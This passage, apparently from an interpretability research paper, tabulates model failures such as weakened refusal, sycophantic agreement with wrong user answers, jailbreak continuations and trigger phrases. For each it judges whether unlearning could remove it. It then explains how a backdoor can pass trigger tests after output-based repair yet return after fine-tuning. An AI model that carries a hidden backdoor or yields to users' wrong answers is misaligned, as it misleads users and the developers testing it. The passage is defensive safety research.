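| Reasoning training that weakens refusal | Suppression | Removing the suppressor restores refusal, but some of it may serve reasoning |
| An invented paper by a well-known researcher | Suppression by a reused familiarity signal | Without that signal, the model would also decline questions it can answer |
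| Chocolate in every recipe | An added connection | Cutting the connection should leave knowledge of cooking intact |
| A Latin phrase that switches the language | An added recogniser driving reused language heads | Removing the recogniser could work, while removing the heads would harm ordinary French or German |
| A constant bias from narrow fine-tuning | Added | Removing the bias improved predictions of ordinary text in two of three models |
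| Bad advice that spreads to other subjects | Existing personas, perhaps newly connected to the assistant | Cutting the connection would be cheaper than deleting the personas, which also serve fiction |
| Harmful answers | An existing ability that training made more separable | Pruning removes much of it, with some loss of knowledge and more needless refusals |
| Giving in to a user's wrong answer | Mostly reuse | Pruning also weakens justified corrections |
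| Continuing a harmful answer that an attacker began | Reuse | Deletion would damage the ability to continue any text consistently |

Some failures have no learned component that unlearning could delete. In many jailbreaks, the prompt supplies whatever suppresses refusal, and the weights involved are otherwise used for ordinary tasks. Most of Qwen3-1.7B's invented answers occur because the model lacks both the facts and the habit of declining, so fixing them requires adding what is missing.

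Even where deletion is the right repair, the usual methods may not achieve it. If a developer finds a backdoor and uses a loss on the model's outputs to train it to ignore the trigger, the training may add a suppressor and leave the recogniser in place. The model would then pass every test with the trigger phrase, but the backdoor could return after a customer fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. It would be better to prune the recogniser's weights, then check the repair by comparing how fast the backdoor returns with how fast a model that never had the backdoor learns it.
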